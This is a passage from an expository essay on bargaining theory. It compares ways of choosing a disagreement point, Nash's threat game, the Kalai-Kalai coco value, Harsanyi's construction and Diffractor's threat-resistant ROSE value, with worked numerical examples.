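*Bargaining with set-valued disagreement* (Basu, 1994) also uses no probabilities. It develops axioms for negotiations in which a breakdown could lead to any of a set of payoffs. One of the resulting rules applies even when the set contains every feasible outcome.

A simpler way to get a single fallback point from a set of equilibria is to give each player their worst payoff in any of them, as Esteban and Sákovics suggest in *Endogenous bargaining power*. In the running game, this again gives (0.75, 0.6), because the mixed equilibrium is the worst for both players. If we considered only the pure equilibria, the fallback would be (1, 1) and the agreement (4, 4). We therefore still have to decide which equilibria are plausible enough to include, and the mixed one's fragility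 is a reason to leave it out.

### Deriving the fallback from the feasible set

*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) tries to do without information about the equilibria. It assumes that if talks fail, a fair lottery picks one of the players, who then chooses the outcome. In the running game, player 1 would choose (8,0) and player 2 would choose (0,8), so the expected disagreement point is (4,4). This is already on the frontier, so the players have nothing to bargain over. But this fallback works only if someone can enforce the winner's choice after talks fail. Player 1 can get 8 only if player 2 plays C and accepts 0, and player 2 could get 1 by playing A instead.

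Vartiainen (2007) cites a result by Conley and colleagues that no rule that ignores the disagreement point satisfies the standard axioms of bargaining theory. For example, in the triangle with corners (0,0), (8,0) and (0,8), symmetry and efficiency require the rule to pick (4,4). The triangle with corners (2,0), (8,0) and (2,6) is a smaller copy, so invariance requires the midpoint of its sloping edge, (5,3). But the small triangle lies inside the large one and contains (4,4), so independence requires (4,4) there too. Vartiainen's "extended Nash solution" generates a reference point from the feasible set. It is guaranteed to have a single value when the set has no straight edges, but this guarantee doesn't cover the running game.

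Esteban and Sákovics assume that we know how a conflict would turn out for any set of outcomes the players might fight over, not just the original one. In their example, two siblings have to divide ten euros. A legal dispute would waste seven and leave one sibling with two euros and the other with one. Both should therefore accept a partial agreement that guarantees them these amounts, and restrict any dispute to the remaining seven euros. A dispute over the seven would again give the stronger sibling twice as much as the weaker one, so they can extend the partial agreement, and so on. If this ratio holds at every step, they end up with 20/3 and 10/3 euros. Nash's rule would add half of the seven euros to each sibling's disagreement payoff, giving 5.5 and 4.5.

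The siblings' process rests on a weak form of Nash's independence axiom, which requires only that the agreement stay the same when we remove outcomes that give some player less than disagreement would. Each removal changes what the players could fight over, which changes the disagreement point, and the axiom applies again. Esteban and Sákovics prove that the process ends at one efficient agreement if small changes in the feasible set cause only small changes in the outcome of conflict, and if conflict always gives at least one player more than their worst remaining outcome.

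They object to Nash's equal division of the surplus because the more wasteful the conflict is, the closer the agreement comes to equality, however unequal the players' strength. The objection is reasonable if strength in the conflict should count in the agreement, but meeting it makes the choice of equilibrium more important. Suppose the players in the running game start with the outcomes where neither gets less than 0, and any later dispute divides payoff in the same proportions as the first. Then the fallback (A,A) leads to (6,2) and (B,B) leads to (2,6), so the two possible agreements are twice as far apart as under Nash's rule.

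It is also unclear what a later dispute would be in this game. Lawyers can fight over seven euros as easily as over ten, but this game has only one table of payoffs. If every breakdown led to (A,A), the disagreement point would be (3,1) at each step. The process would then stop after removing the outcomes worse than (3,1) for either player, leaving every frontier point that gives player 1 between 3 and 7.

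### Correlated equilibria

Piero Tedeschi's *Bargained-correlated equilibria* (1995) came up in the 2010 discussion as a possible answer. The participant who had asked the question read it and found its argument for a particular disagreement point plausible, but worried that the players could never reach that point. The minimax levels in the game with D have that problem.

Diffractor proposes that players who can pay each other agree on a fallback they can reach, a correlated equilibrium, and divide the remaining surplus equally. This fallback is as credible as a Nash equilibrium. Diffractor adds that agents who can carry out any joint plan could presumably still coordinate after negotiations break down. But this argument may also support fallbacks that aren't equilibria, because agents who could still enforce plans after a breakdown, such as programs that read each other's code, would not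 be limited to equilibria.

Correlated equilibria also form a convex set. The condition that no player gains by deviating is a set of linear inequalities in the probabilities of the joint actions, so if two lotteries meet it, any mixture of them does too. Independent play lacks this property, as the example with private coins showed. Because the set is convex, the possible fallbacks have their own frontier, and we can apply bargaining theory to it.

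In the running game, the payoffs from correlated equilibria fill the triangle with corners (3,1), (1,3) and (0.75, 0.6). Removing C leaves each player with two actions. For games of that size, *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria* (Peeters and Potters, 1999) shows how to find the set's extreme points from the Nash equilibria. Some correlated equilibria occasionally recommend a mismatch, but their payoffs all lie inside the triangle.

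The efficient edge of the triangle is the segment from (3,1) to (1,3). The players can reach any point on it by flipping a public coin with the right bias, and using these points as fallbacks leads to every agreement between (5,3) and (3,5). Correlation lets the players compromise on a fallback, but it doesn't determine which compromise they should make. Diffractor acknowledges this and asks whether there is a principled way to call one correlated equilibrium less fair than another.

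Computers can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the work grows manageably with the size of the game, whereas Nash equilibria are hard to compute. But this doesn't settle which equilibrium to use as the fallback, because different algorithms may find different correlated equilibria. Players who adopt an algorithm may therefore also be choosing who gets more.

### Bargaining over the fallback

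Since the possible fallbacks have a frontier, the players could bargain over the fallback first. A commenter on Diffractor's post suggests this but warns that it could lead to an infinite regress, because the first round of bargaining needs a fallback too.

Suppose that in the running game, the players would play the mixed equilibrium if they failed to agree on a fallback. They start at (0.75, 0.6) and bargain over the triangle of correlated equilibria. The triangle's frontier lies on x + y = 4, so Nash's rule again gives them equal gains and picks (2.075, 1.925). They use this as the disagreement point for the main bargain and reach (4.075, 3.925), as they would have without the extra round. If they start at (3, 1) instead, they are already on the triangle's frontier, so the first round changes nothing and the agreement is still (5, 3).

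Under Nash's rule, moving the disagreement point straight towards the agreement doesn't change the agreement, because both players' gains shrink by the same percentage. The extra round in the running game moves the disagreement point this way, because both frontiers have slope −1 and so both rounds move the players in the same direction. A third or fourth round would change nothing, since after the first round the fallback is already efficient among the equilibria, but the result still depends on the initial fallback.

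The extra round changes the agreement if the line between the two pure equilibria and the main frontier have different slopes. Suppose (B,B) gives the players (1,5) instead of (1,3). The line is now twice as steep as the main frontier, and the mixed equilibrium gives about (0.75, 0.71). Bargaining directly from the mixed equilibrium leads to (4.02, 3.98). If the players bargain over the fallback first, player 2 gains twice as much as player 1 in that round, because a shift towards (B,B) gives her 2 for every 1 that he loses. The fallback becomes about (1.95, 3.11) and the agreement (3.42, 4.58). Player 2 would therefore insist on the extra round and player 1 would refuse it, so they would have to bargain over the procedure as well.

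An extra round can also limit the effect of a lopsided starting point. In the original game with D, the minimax levels (−5, 0.6) favour player 2 more than any equilibrium does. If the players use these levels as the starting point for choosing a correlated equilibrium, Nash's rule picks the end of the segment, (1,3). With that equilibrium as the fallback, the main agreement is (3,5), instead of the (1.2, 6.8) they would reach by using the minimax levels directly.

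The commenter hopes that the set of possible fallbacks would shrink with each round. At some point, the effort of further calculation would outweigh the possible gain, and one player would let the other choose or leave the choice to chance. In the running game, the set never gets smaller than the segment from (3,1) to (1,3), so 2 units of payoff remain at stake however many rounds the players add.

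The players could narrow the range of possible agreements by guaranteeing each other a payoff of 3, since all three equilibria lead to agreements that give each player at least that much. Bargaining from (3,3) would then lead to (4,4). But a player who is confident about the fallback has no reason to accept this. If player 1 expects (A,A) after a breakdown, the guarantee would reduce the payoff he expects from an agreement from 5 to 4. Something must also enforce the guarantee if the later talks fail, because no equilibrium gives (3,3).

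A more detailed model of the bargaining can add possibilities instead of identifying the right fallback. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies players who take turns making offers and play an ordinary game in each period without an agreement. It finds that the whole negotiation can have several equilibria, even when the players' strategies must be credible at every stage. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) narrows the outcomes with axioms, one of which requires that play after a breakdown not depend on how the breakdown happened. All the equilibria that satisfy its axioms produce the same welfare. In the running game, such an axiom would stop player 2 from demanding (B,B) as compensation whenever player 1 had caused the breakdown, but it would let the players expect (A,A) after every breakdown, or (B,B)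 after every breakdown.

Another commenter on Diffractor's post would set the disagreement point at whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. Nobody observes the conflicts that players avoid, so the commenter suggests assuming that agreement sometimes fails and using the observed consequences. If past failures between these players had always ended in (A,A), that would be a good reason to use (3,1). Using past failures this way would also give each player a reason to let early talks fail, if they expected to win the contest over which equilibrium followed. Player 1 would lose 2 if he got 3 from (A,A) instead of 5 from an agreement. But if he expected only 3 from an agreement based on (B,B), he would lose nothing from a breakdown that ended in (A,A), and it would improve his position in every later negotiation.

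## Threats chosen to improve the bargain

The disagreement point affects the agreement even if the talks never fail, so each player has a reason to shape it beforehand. Nash (1953) added this step to the theory in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Before bargaining, each player commits to a threat, which is a strategy the player must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and Nash's rule then picks the agreement. Because the threats are binding, nobody has to predict which equilibrium would follow a breakdown. In a 1950 version of the paper for the RAND Corporation, Nash derived the solution both from axioms and by modeling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game.

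John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later distinguished between fixed and variable threats, in a passage quoted in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011). Threats are fixed if the situation determines what the players get without an agreement, as when Bill and Jack keep their own goods. They are variable if each player can choose among several ways to retaliate and can commit to one of them. The running game has variable threats if something can hold the players to their threats.

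### A contest over the difference

On a frontier x + y = S, if carrying out the threats would give player 1 a payoff of a and player 2 a payoff of b, the agreement is ((S + a − b)/2, (S − a + b)/2). As with the equilibrium fallbacks, only the difference a − b matters. Player 1 wants to make it as large as possible, and player 2 wants to make it as small as possible.

The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem it has a single value v. Player 1 has a threat, possibly mixed, that keeps the difference at least v no matter what player 2 threatens, and player 2 has one that keeps it at most v no matter what player 1 threatens. Each player may have several such threats, but any of player 1's paired with any of player 2's produces the difference v and so the same agreement.

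In the running game, the differences between player 1's payoff and player 2's are:

| | Player 2 threatens A | Player 2 threatens B | Player 2 threatens C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 threatens A** | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| **Player 1 threatens B** | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| **Player 1 threatens C** | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The entry for (A, B) is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, which makes it a saddle point. Neither player can move the difference in their own favor by changing only their own threat, so the value is 1. These threats give the players (0, −1), and Nash's rule adds 4.5 to each payoff, so the agreement is (4.5, 3.5).

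Player 1's advantage comes entirely from the −1 that player 2 receives at (A,B). If the payoffs there were (0,0) instead, the game would be symmetric, the value would be 0, and the players would agree on (4,4).

(A,B) is not an equilibrium. If talks failed and the players were free to reconsider, player 1 could raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to B, or player 2 could raise hers from −1 to 1 by switching to A. Both also do worse at (A,B) than in any equilibrium, since even the mixed one gives them (0.75, 0.6). Nash's method therefore gets a unique answer by assuming that players can bind themselves to threats that would hurt them to carry out.

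It also matters that both players can commit to a threat. If only player 1 could commit, he would threaten A, player 2 would also play A if bargaining broke down, and the agreement would be (5,3). If only player 2 could commit, she would threaten B, and the agreement would be (3,5).

Being able to commit to a harmful action doesn't always make it valuable. Suppose that player 2 again has the action D, which gives both players −5. Whatever player 1 threatens, D makes the difference between their threat payoffs 0, so player 2 would threaten D instead of B and the agreement would move to (4,4). D gains her half a unit here, whereas it gained her 2.875 when the minimax levels served as the disagreement point. If D gave her −6 and player 1 −5, threatening it would be no better for her than threatening B.

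### Threats when the frontier is curved

If the players can't transfer payoff one for one, the frontier is usually curved, and one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. The threat game still has a single solution, but showing this takes more steps.

On a smooth frontier, the product of gains is largest where the line from the disagreement point to the agreement rises as steeply as the frontier falls. Suppose the feasible set is the disc x² + y² ≤ 25, whose frontier is the arc from (0,5) to (5,0). The arc has slope −4/3 at (4,3), so every disagreement point on the line of slope 4/3 that runs up to (4,3), such as (1,−1) or (2.5,1), leads to that agreement.

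Each point of the frontier has a line like this. The frontier and the lines both get steeper as we move along the frontier in player 1's favour, so the lines never cross inside the feasible set. Each disagreement point therefore leads to exactly one agreement, and the points below a given line lead to agreements that are better for player 1 and worse for player 2. The players' interests in choosing threats are still completely opposed, although one player's gain may differ in size from the other's loss.

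A fixed-point argument shows that a solution exists. If player 2's threat is fixed and player 1 mixes two threats, the disagreement point lies on the segment between the points that those two threats produce. The disagreement points that lead to at least a given payoff for player 1 all lie on one side of a line, so if two threats both secure that payoff, any mixture of them does too. The same holds for player 2. A fixed-point theorem of the kind that guarantees equilibria in ordinary games therefore also guarantees a pair of threats that are best replies to each other.

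Suppose there are two such pairs, (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂). Player 1 does at least as well from (s₁, s₂) as from (t₁, s₂), because s₁ is his best reply to s₂. He does at least as well from (t₁, s₂) as from (t₁, t₂), because t₂ is the reply to t₁ that hurts him most. So the first pair is at least as good for him as the second. The same reasoning with the pairs swapped shows that the second is at least as good for him as the first, so both lead to the same agreement.

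### The cooperative-competitive value

Kalai and Kalai found a direct formula for games with transferable utility. They split the game into a cooperative game and a competitive game, both with the same actions as the original. In the cooperative game, each player receives the average of the two original payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the competitive game, each receives half of the difference between their own original payoff and the other's, so the game is zero-sum. Adding the two games cell by cell gives back the original.

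In the cooperative part, the players choose the best cell, and in the competitive part, they play their minimax strategies. The sum of the two results is the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, which a computer can find in polynomial time.

The best cell in the cooperative part of the running game gives each player 4. The competitive part is the table of differences divided by two, so its value is 1/2 for player 1 and −1/2 for player 2. The coco value is therefore (4.5, 3.5), the same as Nash's agreement. If the players can pay each other, they could reach it by playing (C,C) and having player 2 pay player 1 half a unit. If they can't, player 2 could play C while player 1 plays A with probability 1/8 and C otherwise.

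Kalai and Kalai's main example has two hot-dog sellers, who each choose between an airport with demand for 40 hot dogs and a beach with demand for 100. If they choose the same place, they split its sales. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. They earn the most together, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the first would earn $50 and the second $100. The coco value splits the $240 equally, then adjusts each share by half the $50 difference in beach earnings, giving the first seller 120 − 25 = $95 and the second 120 + 25 = $145. To reach this split, the second pays the first $55 to stay at the airport. Going to the beach is also each seller's best reply to the other, so these threats form an equilibrium, and the sellers could reach the same agreement without any power to commit.

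Several older theories give the same formula. Nash, Howard Raiffa (1953), and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal (1978) all let the players choose threats first, then applied different rules to the disagreement point, including Nash's rule, the egalitarian rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. When players can pay each other without limit, all three rules divide the surplus equally. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, for example, gives each player the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is the whole surplus for both players. Each theory therefore gives player 1 the payoff (S + a − b)/2, so player 1 chooses a threat to raise a − b and player 2 chooses one to lower it. In his 1960 dissertation, Selten derived the same value for games with transferable utility by a different method.

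Whether these theories agree depends on whether the players can pay each other. Without payments, the frontier in the running game stops at (8,0), so from the point (0,−1) player 1 can gain at most 8, while player 2 can gain 9. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would then give about (4.24, 3.76) instead of (4.5, 3.5).

### Axioms for the whole game

Nash's 1950 axioms justify only the step from a disagreement point to an agreement. Kalai and Kalai give axioms for the whole path from a game to its value, and prove that only the coco value satisfies them. Five are enough when the players have no private information:

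- The players' values add up to the largest total they can reach.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A player never benefits from losing an action.
- If one player gets more than the other in every cell, that player's value is at least as large as the other's.
- Removing an action changes nothing if a mixture of the player's other actions has the same effects.

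The proof starts by shifting the payoffs so that the coco value is (0,0). The largest total is then 0, and player 1 has a strategy that always gives him at least as much as player 2 gets. The proof then adds an action for player 2 that gives both players a payoff of 0. The largest total stays at 0 and player 2's value can't fall, so player 1's value can't rise. Next, the proof restricts player 1 to his strategy, which again can't raise his value. He now gets at least as much as player 2 in every cell, so his value is at least as large as hers. The extra action keeps the largest total at 0, so the two values still add up to 0 and his is at least 0. Since neither change raised his value, it was at least 0 in the original game too. The same argument shows that player 2's value is at least 0, and since the two values add up to 0, both must be 0.

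The third axiom lets harmful threats affect the coco value. Kalai and Kalai consider two neighbours who share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The coco value is (3,3), so one waters and the other pays 2. Suppose the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks. If they acted separately, the first would still water the lawn, since 1 is better than 0, and the second would get 5 without paying anything. The coco value remains (3,3) because the first neighbour can threaten to leave the lawn dry, in which case the second would lose 5 and the first only 1.

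The second neighbour might walk away and wait for the other to water. Kalai and Kalai reply that if this worked, each neighbour would have a reason to break their own sprinkler first. The first neighbour could also counter by leaving the gardener an irrevocable instruction to water only if the other pays 4. They think a fair arbitrator has to balance these competing commitments. They concede that the result looks wrong if the first neighbour owns the lawn and the second only enjoys the view, since the owner would be charging for something she wanted to do anyway. The payoffs are identical in the two stories, so a rule based only on payoffs cannot treat them differently.

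The fourth axiom limits how much a player can gain by making a threat. Suppose only player 1 has a choice, and his first action gives each player a payoff of 2. If his second action gives him 2 and player 2 nothing, the coco value is (3,1), because he loses nothing by carrying out the threat. If the second action instead gives him a large loss and player 2 nothing, the coco value is (2,2). A rule that uses minimax levels as the disagreement point picks (3,1) in both cases.

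Kalai and Kalai call the first threat credible and the second non-credible, but the coco value doesn't require a threat to be credible in the sense that the player would want to carry it out. If the second action gave player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 nothing, he would lose 1 by using it and she would lose 2. The coco value would still give him 2.5, because her loss would be larger.

### Threats and private information

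A player who doesn't know the other's strength can't calculate the competitive part, but sometimes the players can act it out instead. In another example from Kalai and Kalai, two professional wrestlers compete for $1,000 and would share a further $500 if they put on a choreographed show. They may disagree about who would win a real fight, so they could hold a private match first, then perform the show and arrange a payment so that the winner of the private match gets $1,250 and the loser gets $250. If player 1 wins real fights with probability p, his expected payoff is 1000p + 250, which is exactly his coco value, and neither wrestler needs to know p.

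For general games with private information, Kalai and Kalai add a sixth axiom, under which a player never benefits from knowing less. In a version of the hot-dog game, the beach has demand for 200 hot dogs in sunshine and none under cloud, and the two are equally likely. If neither seller knows the weather, the value gives the first seller $95 and the second $145. If only the first learns the weather, the amounts become $115 and $145, and if only the second learns it, $85 and $175. The first seller therefore loses $10 when only the second learns the weather, even though the total rises by $20.

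To make such agreements work after the players have learned their private information, Kalai and Kalai assume that the relevant facts become known after play, which they describe as a severe restriction. Their arbitration scheme is voluntary, so in some equilibria the players accept arbitration and receive the coco value, and in others they refuse it and play an equilibrium of the original game. If they refused in the running game, it would again be unclear whether they would play (A,A) or (B,B). The power to commit therefore doesn't guarantee the coco value, which is a proposal for which equilibrium to expect when commitments are possible.

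### The same decomposition in bargaining problems

*A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2025) applies the idea to bargaining problems, where the inputs are a feasible set and a disagreement point instead of a table of actions. It introduces a decomposition for bargaining solutions and uses it to define the coco axiom. The Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and is invariant to rescaling.

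The connection is easiest to see on the frontier x + y = S, where Nash's rule gives player 1 half of S plus half of a − b. The first term depends on what the players can achieve together, and the second on how much better one does than the other without an agreement. The egalitarian rule gives the same result on this frontier, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule if payments are unlimited. The theorem therefore has to distinguish the rules by their results on other frontiers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is invariant to rescaling, so it must violate the coco axiom. Like Lensberg's condition, the coco axiom leads to Nash's rule without the independence axiom.

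### Harsanyi's construction

The coco value needs a common currency, which Nash's rule does not. Diffractor describes a way to combine them by inventing a currency. At any point on a smooth frontier, the slope gives the rate at which small changes in one player's payoff trade against changes in the other's. We can use this rate to convert both players' payoffs into imaginary money, calculate the coco value and convert the result back. If the result is the point where we started, neither player owes the other a payment, and that point is the solution.

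Suppose the disagreement point for the same disc is (1,−1), and either player can impose it by refusing to agree. At the candidate (3,4), one unit of player 1's payoff is worth 3 in imaginary money and one unit of player 2's is worth 4. The largest total is 25, and the disagreement payoffs are worth 3 and −4, a difference of 7. The coco value is therefore (16, 9) in money, which converts back to about (5.33, 2.25). This point lies outside the disc, and it shows that (3,4) gives player 1 too little. At the candidate (4,3), the unit values are 4 and 3. The total and the difference are still 25 and 7, so the coco value is still (16, 9) in money. Dividing by the new unit values gives (4,3), which is both the candidate itself and the Nash agreement.

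Diffractor came to this construction from the coco value and then found that Harsanyi had published an equivalent one in 1963. Harsanyi started from Nash's rule and extended it to games without a definite disagreement point. Multiplying a player's utility by a constant divides that player's weight by the same constant, so the agreement stays the same. If we multiply player 2's payoffs in the running game by ten, a unit of player 1's payoff becomes worth ten of hers, and the solution becomes (4.5, 35), which is the same outcome as before.

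Three familiar solutions are special cases of this construction. When either player can impose a fixed disagreement point, it gives the Nash solution. With two players and transferable utility, it gives the coco value. With transferable utility and any number of players, it gives a form of the Shapley value. The Shapley value divides a group's earnings by giving each member the amount they add to the total when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

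With two players, this average gives each the amount they could claim alone plus half of the surplus. In the running game, the competitive part lets player 1 claim 0.5 and player 2 claim −0.5. The surplus over these claims is 8, so the Shapley value is (4.5, 3.5). If the claims were the minimax levels, the same formula would again give (4.075, 3.925). The Shapley formula doesn't specify what each player can claim alone, and Harsanyi's construction determines these claims through a contest of threats. With more than two players, it sets up such a contest between every coalition and everyone outside it, using the same weights on the players' payoffs in each contest. These larger games can have more than one solution.

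*Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010) also connects threats to the Shapley value. It uses a bargaining procedure for any number of players, in which the players commit to threats. Diffractor admires how Harsanyi's construction unites these solutions, but warns against adopting it automatically because it gives players a reason to develop ever nastier threats.

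## Solutions meant to reward threats less

Under the coco value, a player gains from being able to hurt the other, even in ways the player would never choose for their own sake. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple case. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and care only about money. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Under the coco value, he would send her $4,750. Pressing the button would leave her with $9,500 and him with nothing, so she gets half of their joint $20,000 plus half of the $9,500 difference. She ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250.

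Owning the button is worth $4,750, even though nobody presses it. Suppose each of two players can buy a button for $2,000. If only one buys, the buyer ends up with $12,750 and the other with $5,250. If both buy, the threats cancel out and each ends up with $8,000. Each player does better by buying, no matter what the other does, so together they waste $4,000 on buttons.

### Sympathy and existing norms

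A commenter on Diffractor's second post about these solutions doubted that there is a real problem. The commenter argued that a person's utility includes concern for other people, and that counting this concern already removes some of the ugliness. The commenter also argued that morality reflects bargains people have already struck, so thinking about open threats feels like discarding those bargains and starting again. On this view, the coco value could be the right ideal even though its threats are unpleasant to think about.

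The first part of this reply doesn't help if the players are selfish, as Alice and Bob are. Even if Alice were sympathetic, her threat would have value as long as pressing the button would hurt her less than it would hurt Bob. To remove that value, she would have to mind his loss as much as losing $9,500 of her own.

Norms work better when the players can do each other equal harm. If both can buy a button, both would sign a ban, since it saves each $2,000. But if only Alice can buy one, she has no reason to sign for free. Buying and pressing the button would leave her with $7,500 and Bob with nothing, so the coco value gives her $13,750, which includes $3,750 for promising not to buy it. A norm that selfish players negotiate would still favour whoever could do more harm.

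### The axiom to give up

Only the coco value satisfies the axioms of Kalai and Kalai, so any replacement must violate at least one of them. Diffractor gives up the axiom that a player never benefits from losing an action, because an extra option can reasonably make a player worse off. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent swerves. If that car had a steering wheel, the opponent could demand that its driver swerve some of the time.

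The proof for the coco value relies on the inference that player 1 must do at least as well with all his actions available as he would if he could only carry out his threat. Diffractor rejects this inference, because although we might pay a lot to someone whom bad luck had locked into a harmful action, that's no reason to pay as much to someone who could do something else.

### When only one player has a choice

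In 2022, Diffractor proposed a replacement called the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value. Like the coco value, it starts from games where the players can pay each other.

The simplest case is a game where only one player has a choice. Suppose player 1 in the running game is stuck with A. Player 2 then chooses between (3,1), (0,−1) and (8,0). Without a payment from player 1, she would play A and get 1. The total is largest if she plays C, and player 1 can persuade her to by paying her 1, plus a cent so that she prefers it to A. Ignoring the cent, the ROSE value is (7,1). The coco value is (4.5, 3.5), because she can threaten to play B, which would leave her 2 worse off and him 3 worse off compared with A.

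Diffractor proved that in one-sided games like this, only the ROSE value meets five conditions:

- The payoffs add up to the largest total.
- Each player gets at least their minimax level.
- Adding an action that duplicates existing ones changes nothing.
- The player with the choice never gains by losing an action.
- Nothing changes if that player acquires free buttons that destroy either player's payoff.

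The proof starts with a game where player 2 has only C and a button R that yields (7,1). She can secure 1 by pressing R, and player 1 gets at least 7 whichever she chooses. The largest total is 8, so the value must be (7,1). Giving her the destructive buttons changes nothing, by assumption. She can then reproduce A by pressing R and destroying 4 of player 1's payoff, and B by pressing R and destroying 7 of his and 2 of hers, so adding A and B changes nothing either. Removing R and the destructive buttons leaves the original game. She has lost options, so she can't get more than 1, and she can still secure 1 by playing A. Player 1 gets the other 7.

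This result gives little to anyone who has something to offer. One commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to a customer or throw it away. The ROSE price is one cent, however much the customer wants bread. If they agree before he bakes and the ingredients cost $1, the price is $1.01. He makes one cent of profit, whereas the coco value would give him half of the surplus.

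### The procedure for two players

When both players have choices, a fair coin decides who moves first. Suppose it is player 1.

1. Player 1 commits to a strategy, which may be mixed. Player 2 sees the probabilities but not the action he draws.
2. Left alone, she would play her best reply. He offers to guarantee her what that reply would give her if she instead plays whatever makes their total largest. He keeps the rest, and chooses his strategy to make the rest as large as possible. Call this amount e₁.
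3. She makes a counter-offer. They play the pair of actions with the largest total in the whole game, S. He still gets e₁, and she keeps S − e₁.

If player 2 moves first, player 2 gets e₂ and player 1 gets S − e₂. The ROSE value averages each player's payoffs over the two orders, so player 1 gets (S + e₁ − e₂)/2. This is the coco formula with e₁ − e₂ in place of the difference between the threat payoffs.

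The secrecy in the first step ensures that nobody falls below their minimax level. Diffractor credits Alex Mennen with a game that shows why. Alice calls heads, calls tails or passes, and Bob calls heads or tails. She wins 1 from him if the calls match, loses 1 if they differ and wins 0.5 if she passes. Bob can limit his expected loss to 0.5 by tossing a coin. If the second mover could see the first mover's call, Bob would lose 0.5 when moving second and 1 when moving first, an average of 0.75.

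In the running game, S is 8, and either player can bring the total to 8 by playing C, whatever the other does. The player who moves first therefore only has to minimize what the other can get from a best reply. When player 1 moves first, he mixes A and B to hold player 2 to her minimax level of 0.6, which leaves him 7.4. When player 2 moves first, she holds him to 0.75 in the same way and keeps 7.25. Averaging over the two orders gives (4.075, 3.925), compared with (4.5, 3.5) under the coco value.

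These are the same payoffs as in the agreement based on minimax levels. The two methods give different results if player 2 also has the action D, which gives both players −5. Adding D moved the minimax-based agreement to (1.2, 6.8), but it does not change the ROSE value. If player 2 moved first and played D, player 1's best reply would be worth −5 and the total would be −10, so player 2 would keep −5 instead of 7.25.

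### How far the resistance goes

Diffractor proved a general version of this. Suppose every player gets buttons that destroy up to some fixed amount of any other player's payoff, and can press them alongside any other action without lowering their own payoff. The ROSE value stays the same however powerful the buttons are. If player 2 commits to destroying 4 of player 1's payoff, the total payoff falls by 4, and so does the payoff from player 1's best reply. Player 2 keeps the difference between the two, so she gains nothing. For the same reason, Alice's button doesn't get her any money from Bob. If she moved first and pressed it, she would keep $9,500 instead of $10,000.

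The theorem doesn't cover harm that depends on how the other player responds. Player 1's mixture of A and B is a mild example, since it makes player 2's selfish replies less rewarding but leaves the total at 8 if she plays C. Suppose he gains an action E, with payoffs (8,0) against C and (0,−10) against A or B. If he moves first and plays E, her best reply is C, which gives her 0 and him all 8. Adding E raises his ROSE value to 4.375.

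| Change to the running game | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.5, 3.5) | (4.075, 3.925) |
| Player 2 gains D | (4, 4) | (4.075, 3.925) |
| Player 2 can destroy 4 of player 1's payoff for free | (2.5, 5.5) | (4.075, 3.925) |
| Player 1 gains E | (8, 0) | (4.375, 3.625) |
| Player 1 can only play A | (4.5, 3.5) | (7, 1) |

Diffractor acknowledges that ROSE values still reward conditional threats, though in proportion to what the threatener gains and not to the harm. The reward is also capped, because no player's ROSE value exceeds the most that player could get in the game without payments. If both players had perfected such threats, whoever moved first would win outright, and the ROSE value would amount to a coin toss over who wins. In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a successor that provably resists conditional threats, but said that a lot of work remained.

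The ROSE value removes much of the reward for acquiring weapons, but it adds a reward for giving up useful options. In the last row of the table, Player 1 would gain almost 3 by making himself unable to play anything but A. The second neighbour with the shared lawn has a similar incentive. When both sprinklers work, the ROSE and coco values are both (3,3). If the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, the ROSE value becomes (1,5), so he gains 2 by breaking it himself. Kalai and Kalai warned of this incentive.

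### Existence and uniqueness

When players can pay each other, the ROSE value always exists and is unique. With more than two players, it averages over every order in which they could move.

Without payments, Diffractor uses Harsanyi's imaginary currency and looks for a point on the frontier where the ROSE value, calculated at that point's exchange rate, is the point itself. A general theorem guarantees such a point for any value that meets six conditions, but the ROSE value fails one of them. That condition requires that a player whose own payoffs are worth nothing in the currency still receive something for being able to help others, which the cap on the ROSE value prevents. Diffractor hoped to repair the proof, but existence remained unproven in this case.

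Even a two-player bargaining problem with a fixed disagreement point can have more than one ROSE point. Let M₁ and M₂ be the most that each player could get without leaving the other with less than at the disagreement point. At a ROSE point, the frontier falls as steeply as the line from that point to (M₁, M₂) rises. The Nash solution satisfies the same condition, but with the disagreement point in place of (M₁, M₂).

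The disagreement point therefore affects the ROSE point only when it limits what a player could demand. In the triangle under x + y = 8 with disagreement at (0,0), the Nash solution and the ROSE point are both (4,4). If disagreement would instead give player 2 a payoff of −4, the Nash solution moves to (6,2), while the ROSE point stays at (4,4).

But suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0,10) to (8,8) and then to (10,0), with disagreement at (0,0). Nash's rule picks (8,8), which is a ROSE point, as are (5, 8.75) and (8.75, 5). All three give each player at least 5, the average payoff from tossing a coin for who gets their favourite outcome. Diffractor shows that every ROSE point leaves both players at least as well off as this coin toss would.

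Diffractor suggests choosing among several ROSE points by bargaining again, with each player guaranteed at least their payoff at their worst ROSE point. In this example, the second round starts from (5,5) and narrows the range of player 1's possible payoffs from 5–8.75 to about 6.9–8.3. Further rounds approach (8,8). There is no proof that this works in general, and the guarantees would again need enforcing.

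### What counts as a threat

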